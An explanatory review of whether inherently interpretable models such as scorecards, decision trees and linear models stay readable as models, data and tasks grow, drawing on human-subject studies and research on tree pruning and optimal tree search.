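# Does architectural transparency survive scaling? The track record of inherently interpretable models

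## What makes a model transparent by design, and what counts as scale?

An inherently interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose designers intend its structure to explain its outputs. Short decision trees and points scores are familiar examples. Most modern AI systems instead contain millions or billions of numbers set by training, and explaining an output requires applying a separate method afterwards. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers for a long time achieved transparency by design mostly in simple models with few inputs. Some now try to build it into large language models, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can be interpretable at small scale and lose that property at the scale where companies deploy it.

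Take a lender who wants to know whether an applicant will default on a credit card. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, work through a scorecard with three conditions:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses a large share of the available credit | 5 |
| Has been employed for a short time | 3 |
| Is young | 1 |

The lender flags anyone with six points or more. An older applicant with heavy credit use and a new job scores 5 + 3 = 8, so the lender flags her. A tree of three questions gives the same decisions:

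1. Does the applicant use a large share of the available credit? If not, approve.
2. If so, has the applicant been employed for a short time? If yes, flag.
3. If not, is the applicant young? If yes, flag; otherwise approve.

The tree and the score agree on all eight combinations of answers, because an applicant reaches six points only by meeting the first condition and at least one of the other two. The applicant can check the verdict herself and see that lower credit use would have changed it by giving her a score of 3. Real lenders have long worked this way. According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the American credit-scoring company FICO groups its data into five categories with stated weights, from payment history (35%) and amounts owed (30%) down to new credit and credit mix (10% each).

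### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes papers for calling models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguishes three senses of transparency.

*Simulatability* applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.

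*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can state. This rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered features.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, we can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. No such guarantee existed for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote.

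A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the three properties as nested, so that any simulatable model also counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's looser version is more useful for asking what happens as models grow, because it lets a model have one property without the others. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes, a reader can interpret a model's components one by one without understanding the whole model.

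Lipton also warned that no family of models is inherently simulatable. People differ in how much calculation they will tolerate, but only by a few orders of magnitude, and the size of a model can easily exceed that range. A linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A whole tree may also grow much faster than the path through it. A balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints contains 1,023 questions, but each applicant answers only ten, so she could follow her own case without knowing the lender's overall policy.

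Lumadjeng and colleagues trained a model to predict loan default using a single equation, a product of 42 inputs, each raised to its own power. The equation is fully visible, but hardly anyone could use it as an explanation. They then simplified it in stages and measured how much its performance fell, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.10, the share of borrowers in the data who default.

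| Form of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Full equation, 42 inputs | 0.886 |
| Equation cut to about seven inputs | 0.885 |
| Same inputs, keeping only the direction of each effect | 0.642 |
| Points scorecard with yes/no conditions | 0.329 |

Dropping most of the inputs reduced performance almost not at all, but turning the remaining measurements into yes/no conditions reduced it a great deal. The researchers set every cut-off at the median for simplicity, so a carefully tuned scorecard would presumably do better.

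### The case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones with a separate method comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which ones. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and a judge cannot tell whether the current case is one of them.

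An explanation that matches a model's outputs may still not show how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, included race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can track the predictions of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not take race as an input. Other explanations leave out too much. In her heat maps of the image regions that matter to a classifier, the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

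Rudin's alternative for the courts is a list of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also makes data-entry errors likely. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin suggests a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She expects one to exist often because, she argues, when many models predict almost equally well, some of them are probably simple.

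She does not claim this for everything. She is most confident about tables of data with meaningful columns, and she treats interpretability as a spectrum whose definition varies by field. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that partial explanations can still suggest testable hypotheses about a model and reveal unusual cases, provided that someone validates them. That is a fair defence when an engineer is looking for bugs, but a much weaker one when a prisoner who has been refused parole wants the actual reason.

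### Faithfulness is a claim to check

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) raise an objection that applies more directly to Rudin's own position. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. They distinguish *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would signal a wrong answer, but the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning. So neither human approval nor human performance can establish faithfulness.

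The claim is nearly trivial for the three-question loan tree, because the tree is both the explanation and the computation. It is no longer trivial when only part of the computation is readable, or when a component's human-assigned label may not match what it computes.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful is difficult. One common method erases the words that the explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the output changes. Other methods rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will never find a perfectly faithful explanation, and ask them to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

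### How readability fades by degrees

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) asks what people grasp when they understand a simple model, and finds that linear models and trees work in quite different ways. He considers only the function from inputs to output, not whether that function is true of the world.

A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

where the X's are the inputs, the w's their weights and β a constant. A reader grasps it through the formula. Each input contributes separately, and the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output, so whoever knows the model's behaviour at one point knows it everywhere.

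A decision tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and assigns one constant prediction to each. The prediction in one box reveals nothing about neighboring boxes, so the reader has to start with the whole partition and work down. This is manageable while the tree is small, because a sequence of yes/no questions describes each box. But a tree that grows without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, however complicated the pattern.

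Räz then follows two more general models. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

The inputs still contribute separately, so a reader can plot the curves one at a time, but can no longer infer the rest of a curve from one point. The other model, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), adds up straight lines with a bend and products of those lines. The products let inputs interact, so the effect of one can depend on the value of another. A reader can still plot the effects of single inputs and of pairs, but plots stop helping when three or more inputs interact.

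Räz uses these cases to identify four dimensions along which readability declines: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the curvature of single effects, and the degree and complexity of interactions. Because these dimensions trade off against one another, he doubts that a single score can measure a model's interpretability. Deep neural networks are at the unreadable end of all four.

### Neural networks in brief

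A neural network performs simple arithmetic in a series of *layers*, using *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A typical layer is made up of *neurons*, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The list of numbers that one layer passes to the next is the *hidden state*, and the length of the list is its *dimension*.

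A language model operates on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each converted into a list of numbers. The network outputs one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe each transformer layer as two additions to the hidden state h:

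h′ = h + Attention(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it assigns the available tokens weights that sum to one and mixes in information from them in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Every layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is the sum of the input and all the components' contributions. Each contribution depends on everything the earlier layers added, so the sum's resemblance to a generalized additive model does little to help a reader interpret it.

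Interpreting a network neuron by neuron often fails, because a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens alike. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks.

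For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −½, which becomes 0 when the model replaces negative values with zero. When two features are active at strength 1, they interfere, and each reads only ½. The scheme therefore works well when features are rare and seldom coincide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need their own directions with less interference.

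Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons acquired several meanings even though the network had enough neurons to give each meaning its own. Whatever the cause, a neuron with several unrelated meanings fails the test of decomposability.

### Three kinds of scale

"Scale" can mean a larger model, more training data or a harder task. These tend to increase together, so it is easy to attribute a loss of transparency to the wrong one. Roughly, each makes a different kind of transparency harder to maintain.

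Models become harder to simulate as they grow. In a linear model with 10,000 meaningful inputs, each weight still has a stated role and the proof about training still holds, but nobody can work through the sum by hand.

More data makes algorithmic transparency harder to maintain, at least for trees and rule lists. The standard tree-building method considers splitting each input at the values found in the data, so more distinct values mean more candidate trees. Finding the best small tree is computationally hard. Rudin remarks that checking every possible rule list could take longer than the lifetime of the universe, even on a fairly small dataset. The algorithm behind her three-rule list avoided this by using theorems to eliminate most of the search. When no such shortcut works, programmers use methods that add one condition at a time, with no guarantee about the result. These methods might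 produce a model with 200 conditions where five would do, and that model would lose simulatability too.

Decomposability is harder to maintain on harder tasks. Lipton observes that linear models often match neural networks only after experts have heavily engineered the inputs, which makes those inputs harder to interpret. Even with ordinary inputs, a model's weights can mislead if the model doesn't suit the task. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used mortality data to set up a problem in which only age and body mass index should matter, then made the true relationship less and less linear. Even moderate non-linearity led a linear model to put weight on irrelevant inputs. The weights were still readable, but they would have given readers the wrong idea of what drives mortality.

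## How large a model can a person follow?

Lipton warned that a model can become too large for a person to follow, but he didn't say how large. A few experiments have since tested how well people can use decision trees, rules and linear models of different sizes. People take longer to work out the output of a larger model and sometimes make more errors. Seeing how a model works has done little to improve people's decisions, and in three experiments it made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

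### Seven items and six levels

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite a psychological reason for keeping explanations short. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a meaningful chunk, so the nine letters CIAFBINSA take up only three places for someone who recognizes CIA, FBI and NSA. It is hard to turn this limit into a maximum number of rules or inputs, because several of them may form one chunk and because a reader with the model on a screen doesn't have to memorize it.

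Researchers often borrow a size limit from earlier papers. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) caps its trees at six levels, following previous work on compact trees. A tree of that depth can still contain up to 63 questions.

### Predicting the output

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed answers from the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose sum is converted to a probability) and a tiny neural network, all using artificial data with two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for each product and sum.

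Participants first computed a model's yes/no output with blanks to fill in, then predicted the output after a small change to one input, without the blanks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either question.

| Model | Correct on original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

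With a worksheet, people could run the neural network about as well as the regression; the difference was not statistically significant. But after the change, their answers about the network were no better than guessing. People evidently don't learn much about how a model behaves on similar inputs by completing one calculation. They had trouble even with the regression, although in principle a reader can work out the effect of any change from a linear model's weights.

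Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs when it runs each model. In their example tree, it takes 17 operations to reach an answer five questions down and 32 to reach one ten questions down. Participants took longer as the count rose, but there was a clear drop in accuracy only for trees. They consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which suggests that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. This is weak evidence for a general limit, because the study included no trees or regressions of that size.

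Lage and colleagues tested people on sets of if-then rules of different sizes. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take implausibly long to answer a question. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of fictional aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong.

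Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, so readers took eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded most of the people who struggled with the practice questions. In pilot studies, time pressure made accuracy much worse.

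Naming a combination of conditions didn't help either. Participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination than when they used a name defined on a separate line. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which describes an earlier round of this work, gives the example of calling an alien "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. Miller's chunks work because people already know what the FBI is, so familiar names might do better.

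How hard a tree is to follow depends on whether the reader needs one path or the whole structure. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) surveyed 69 students, IT specialists and data-mining experts, 52 of whom completed all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 endpoints and sorted animals into classes such as mammal and reptile. Difficulty depended most on the depth of the endpoint a participant had to reach. When participants only had to classify an animal, greater depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons, while accuracy stayed at about 98% overall.

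Questions that required using more of the tree were harder. When participants had to find the unusual property of a minority within a class, such as birds that don't fly, they answered 73% correctly. Experts scored 89% and students 64%.

The format matters as well. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, asked business students to classify cases, check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. The students did better with decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry than with trees or rules. Piltaver and colleagues caution that studies using only students may give biased results, because students and experts performed differently in their own survey.

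Predicting an output is also an imperfect test of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations to predict how a classifier would label artificial time series. Only some became highly accurate, even when the explanations were fully correct. The paper notes that people might succeed by associating a highlighted shape with a label, without understanding the rule behind it.

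The largest set of experiments measured prediction, error detection and decision quality together. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments, and for ordinary apartments the models' rounded predictions were identical, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. The two-input model was:

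price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict before seeing its answer. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed most accurately, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the published test statistics. Those who saw all eight weights were the least accurate, behind even those who saw no weights. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

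### Noticing a mistake

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues exploited this flaw by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which is far too high. A participant who could see the formula had all the information needed to spot the problem. Yet people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The effect was modest: the test statistics imply about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

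A less extreme case involved a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, while the model predicted $1,190,000. People who could see the model's weights estimated the price less accurately than those who couldn't, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

The researchers suspected information overload, with the weights distracting participants from the odd layout, and anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. Those who had just worked out the formula's answer had a high price in front of them when they gave their own. Those without the formula often guessed a lower price, apparently because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

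In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model. Seeing the model's weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, 800 people were not asked to guess the model's prediction, so they could not anchor on that guess. Those who saw the weights still stayed closer to the inflated prices, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations, so anchoring on such a guess cannot fully explain the effect.

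Half of the participants in that experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For these participants, visible weights had no significant effect. This supports the overload explanation, though the experiment did not measure attention directly. It also suggests an easy remedy, since software could flag unusual cases automatically.

Visible weights can still help people find errors. The researchers designed their trap by reading the weights, and they say the flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. Unlike the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another, they were auditing the model.

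Shorter explanations may not help people judge a model's overall quality either. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants used post-hoc explanations, which score each input's contribution, to pick the more accurate of two black-box models. The number of inputs in the explanation had no detectable effect on their success (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

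### Making a better decision

In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants with any version of the model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than the 252 people who worked without one. But on average they would have done even better by accepting its predictions. People did not follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input model. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in the two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second.

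The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. The experiment again found no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one.

A newer study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result with a generalized additive model. It asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from six inputs, such as temperature and time of day, with a bonus for accuracy. About half saw plots of the model's six curves. Among participants who had to decide at the start whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the plots chose it, against 60% of those who hadn't. Across all participants, the average error was 109 bicycles with the plots and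 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model's own error was about 80 bicycles.

Letting people adjust the model's predictions had a clearer effect. When participants could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. Their average error was also lower, at 110 bicycles rather than 128.

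The study can't rule out a small benefit from transparency. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect of the size they observed. Participants also saw the plots only once, before they started predicting, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied them. Plots that stayed on the screen and marked the current case might work better.

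People's preferences are a poor substitute for this kind of test. Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified loan equations and rules, then surveyed 36 people about them. Respondents found the simpler versions easier, but the version they would use in practice varied with their profession. The survey did not test whether anyone made better loan decisions, and the apartment experiments show that a model can be easier to follow without improving people's judgment.

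### Small models and inexperienced readers

All of these experiments used small models, partly because larger ones would have exhausted the participants. Slack and colleagues dropped a planned ten-input dataset after seeing how long people took in a pilot. *ReShap* (2026) tested whether 50 people could infer the moves of a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man, but used only one tree and four trials to limit mental effort.

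The results therefore show how performance changes among small models, but give little idea of where it collapses. At one second per line, reading 1,000 rules would take about 17 minutes, but nobody has tested whether people could keep up that pace or would give up first.

Most participants were also members of the public who had never seen the model before and used it for less than an hour, whereas a loan officer may use the same scorecard for years. The experts in the animal survey did much better than students on the hardest questions, so practice or training could raise the limits considerably.

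Several studies also used tasks in which expert knowledge was no help. The inputs in Slack's experiment had names like *a* and *b*, and Lage's rules concerned aliens. This made the comparisons fairer, but participants could not notice when a weight or rule contradicted what they knew about the subject. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents found a tree with meaningful names clearly easier to understand than the same tree with meaningless ones. In a long scorecard, an experienced lender might spot a wrong weight that an online participant would miss, but none of these experiments tested that.

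## Do decision trees stay readable as data grow?

The trees in the animal survey had at most 11 endpoints because the researchers chose their size. Trees that an algorithm builds from data can be far larger, and they often keep growing as the data grow. Some of this growth is unnecessary, and newer algorithms can prevent it. On several tables of loan, court and hospital records, trees with no more than a few dozen questions predict new cases better than deeper ones. The rest is harder to avoid, because some patterns take many yes/no questions about single inputs to describe.

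### Growing a tree and cutting it back

The usual algorithms, such as CART and C4.5, start with all the training examples in one group. They try every available yes/no question, choose the one that best separates the classes, and repeat the process in each of the two resulting groups. A common measure of how mixed a group is, its entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of examples in one class. Entropy is 1 for an evenly mixed group and 0 for a group with only one class.

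Suppose that 50 of 100 borrowers defaulted. One question sorts them into two groups of 50, with 40 defaults in one and 10 in the other, which lowers the average entropy from 1 to 0.72. Another question isolates 20 borrowers who all defaulted but leaves 30 defaults among the other 80, for an average of 0.76. The algorithm picks the question with the lower average. It is *greedy*, meaning that it never goes back to check whether starting with a different question would have led to a better tree.

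Splitting can continue until each endpoint contains only one class. By then, many of the lower questions are based on a handful of examples and reflect accidents of the sample. Most methods therefore add pruning, which replaces a branch with a single endpoint that predicts the branch's most common class. In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1987) warned that accurate trees can be too complex for experts to understand.

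Quinlan's simplest remedy was reduced error pruning, which sets some examples aside while the tree grows and uses them to test the finished tree. Starting at the bottom, it compares the errors each branch makes on these examples with the errors a single endpoint would make, and replaces the branch if the endpoint does no worse. Some methods can also move a lower branch up to replace its parent, which makes the best pruning much harder to find. Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* that the problem then becomes NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

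### Growth without better predictions

Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, tested whether pruning keeps trees small as training data increase. They used 19 public datasets and five pruning methods: C4.5's default, reduced error pruning, a method based on the length of the tree's description, and two versions of a method that penalizes each leaf. They trained on 5% to 100% of the available examples in each dataset, in 5% increments, and measured how the trees changed after accuracy came within about one percentage point of its final level.

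With C4.5's default pruning, accuracy levelled off before the data ran out on 16 of the 19 datasets. On all 16, the trees kept growing, and their size increased almost linearly with the amount of training data. Trees built at the levelling-off point were on average 38% smaller than trees built from all the data, and their accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points lower. In eight cases the smaller tree was more accurate. Three of the five pruning methods failed to stop the growth.

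So a lender could get a more readable tree by deleting data at random. Oates and Jensen also used random deletion to test a more sophisticated method, ROBUST-C4.5, which removes outliers before building the final tree. Much of ROBUST-C4.5's reduction in tree size came from having fewer examples.

They traced the failure of reduced error pruning to the order in which it prunes. Suppose 100 of the held-out borrowers reach a certain question and 40 of them defaulted. A single endpoint predicting "repays" would make 40 errors. The branch below the question fits only noise and makes 48, so it should be removed. But the algorithm prunes the lower parts of the branch first. It turns most of them into "repays" endpoints and keeps one part in which, by luck, a few defaulters ended up together. The branch now makes 38 errors, fewer than the single endpoint's 40, so the algorithm keeps it.

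Pruning lower down can only reduce a branch's errors or leave them unchanged, while the errors of the endpoint that might replace it stay fixed. The comparison therefore increasingly favours the branch. A larger tree has more parts that could survive by luck, and luck matters more when fewer examples are held out. The experiments found more bias in both situations.

In a 1999 follow-up, Oates and Jensen modelled a question that fits pure noise. The probability of pruning it is close to 1 if nothing beneath it has changed, but falls close to 0 after pruning lower down. In *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001) object that the first figure describes a situation that never arises when an algorithm works from the bottom up. They also consider some of the model's assumptions unnecessary, such as the assumption that every lower branch has the same mix of classes. Without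 it, they still prove that the chance of removing a noisy branch has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially as the branch grows, provided that every part of the branch receives at least one held-out example. This supports the original diagnosis that the method works worst on the trees that most need pruning.

Catlett (1991) had earlier reached a less pessimistic conclusion about large trees in *Overpruning Large Decision Trees*. Doubling the training data to 3,000 or 5,000 examples in ten domains, including thyroid disease, sleep disorders and the board game Othello, made the pruned trees about 30–90% larger but significantly reduced their error rates in every domain.

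The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because in six of Catlett's ten domains accuracy improved by less than one percentage point, which Oates and Jensen's procedure would treat as no gain. On one thyroid problem, for example, the error rate fell from 1.29% to 1.08%. That small change eliminates about one mistake in six, and a doctor might well accept a larger tree for it.

Catlett thought that a tree could be too large for people to understand even if all its questions were useful, and proposed cutting it down to a size that the user chooses. The algorithm repeatedly makes the cut that adds the least estimated error per question removed, until the tree is within the limit. In all ten domains, a tree built from the full data and then cut down was more accurate than a tree of the same size built from a tenth of the data. More data can therefore improve the choice of questions without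 adding to their number. But in nine of the domains, the cut tree was significantly less accurate than the uncut one.

### Growth that the pattern requires

One of Catlett's artificial datasets consists of pairs of numbers, and the task is to say which number is larger. The rule is simple, but a tree that can test only one number at a time needs many tests to approximate it.

Each pair can be treated as a point (x, y) in a unit square, with every position equally likely. The correct boundary between "x is greater" and "y is greater" is the diagonal. A tree can cut the square into k vertical strips of width 1/k, then split each strip once on y, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree then has 2k endpoints, and its boundary is a staircase that approximates the diagonal.

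In each strip, the tree errs in two small triangles between the staircase and the diagonal. Both triangles have two perpendicular sides of length 1/(2k), so each has an area of 1/(8k²). The error in one strip is 1/(4k²), and the error over all k strips is

k × 1/(4k²) = 1/(4k)

| Error rate | Strips | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5, so 3 in practice | 6 |
| 1% | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 500 |

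When the correct class depends only on whether x is greater than y, a decision tree needs ten times as many endpoints to cut its error to a tenth. A linear rule gets every case right with the single inequality x − y > 0.

In Catlett's experiment, the error on this task fell from 2.27% to 1.58% when the training data doubled. If the pairs were spread evenly over the square, a tree of strips would need about 22 endpoints to reach the first error rate and 32 to reach the second. Pruning cannot prevent this growth without worsening predictions, because the additional endpoints correct real errors.

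A single path grows much more slowly than the whole tree. With balanced questions about x, classifying a pair takes at most six questions in the 50-endpoint tree and nine in the 500-endpoint tree. A reader can still follow the path to see why the tree classified a particular pair as it did, but will probably not discover from nine cut-offs that the tree is comparing two numbers.

The number of endpoints can also exaggerate a tree's complexity. Golea, Bartlett and colleagues (1997), in *Generalization in decision trees and DNF*, define an "effective" number that is lower when a few endpoints handle most cases:

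N_eff = N × (1 − Σ(Pᵢ − 1/N)²)

Here N is the number of endpoints and Pᵢ is the share of training examples that reach endpoint i. If a tree has 100 endpoints and one handles 90% of the cases, with the rest split equally among the others, its effective number is about 20. Golea and colleagues use this number to set an upper limit on a tree's error on new data, not to measure readability, but a reader could reasonably start with the few endpoints that handle the most cases. This wouldn't help much with the strip tree, because its cases are spread so evenly that its effective number for 50 endpoints is 49.7.

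The better remedy is to change the inputs. If someone adds the difference x − y as a new column, the tree needs only one question. A lender can likewise supply the ratio of debt to income, so the tree doesn't have to approximate it from two columns. But someone has to know or guess which combination matters.

Trees grow more slowly on some datasets. Catlett found that on noise-free data from the Space Shuttle, tree size rose roughly with the cube root of the number of examples, so eight times as much data would only double the size of the tree.

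### Searching for the best small tree

Greedy methods build a large tree and then try to shrink it. An alternative is to specify in advance how much accuracy a new endpoint must contribute, and search for the best tree overall. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe how GOSDT, an influential algorithm from 2020, does this. It looks for the tree with the lowest value of

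share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of endpoints

where λ is a penalty that the user sets. If λ is 0.02, an extra endpoint must correct at least 2% of all training examples to be worth adding.

This penalty limits the size of the tree regardless of the amount of data. With two classes, a single endpoint that always predicts the more common class is wrong at most half the time, so its error plus penalty is at most 0.52. A tree with 27 endpoints would incur 0.54 in penalties alone, so it could never be the best, whether the table has a thousand rows or a million. GOSDT thus rules out the unlimited growth that Oates and Jensen observed, but a small tree may fit a hard pattern poorly. On the x > y problem, the same penalty would favour a tree of three strips over one with more, despite an error of 8.3%.

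Finding the best tree is hard. For k yes/no inputs and a maximum depth of d, the search may have to solve on the order of (2k)ᵈ smaller problems, which is 320 billion for 100 inputs and a depth of five. GOSDT avoids most of this work by keeping upper and lower bounds on what each part of a tree can achieve. If it has found a tree that begins with one question and totals 0.18, and can show that no tree beginning with another question totals less than 0.20, it discards every tree that begins with the other question. It also stores its results so that it doesn't solve the same smaller problem twice.

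Even so, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), optimal methods can typically handle only trees up to depth four on most datasets. Babbar and colleagues found a way to go further by noticing that greedy choices do the most damage near the top of a tree. Their algorithm, SPLIT, considers all combinations of questions for the first few levels, assuming greedy choices below them. It then replaces the greedy branches with optimal ones. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, with a negligible loss in performance. A simpler variant took about one second.

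A newer method reduces the table itself. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, used five datasets with between 10,459 and 786,363 rows. Before the search, they converted each numerical column into yes/no inputs such as "income below $30,000" and "income below $40,000". In a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, this turned 10 columns into 375 inputs.

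Tu and Fan's algorithm keeps only 20 of these inputs at a time. Many rows then look identical, so it merges each set of identical rows into one weighted row. It finds the best tree for this smaller table, then tries other inputs in place of those the tree didn't use. Tu and Fan compared this with a search over all the inputs, giving each method ten minutes per tree.

| Maximum depth | Most questions possible | Median time, all inputs | Median time, 20 inputs at a time |
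|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 98 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | about 10 minutes (the limit) | 18 seconds |
| 5 | 31 | no tree found | 42 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | no tree found | 95 seconds |
| 7 | 127 | no tree found | 224 seconds |

The faster method is no longer guaranteed to find the best tree, because the set of 20 inputs may leave out a useful one. But where both methods produced a tree, their accuracy was nearly the same.

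The deeper trees weren't more accurate on new data. Average test accuracy peaked at depth three for the COMPAS data and the 150,000 borrowers, at depth four for hospital patients with diabetes and for card transactions, and at depth five for home-equity loans. The largest dataset, the card transactions, had 786,363 rows, and its best tree had at most 15 questions. This is strong evidence that a tree doesn't have to become unreadable because a table has more rows. However, all five datasets had at most 113 original columns, and the comparison didn't test whether another kind of model would have predicted better.

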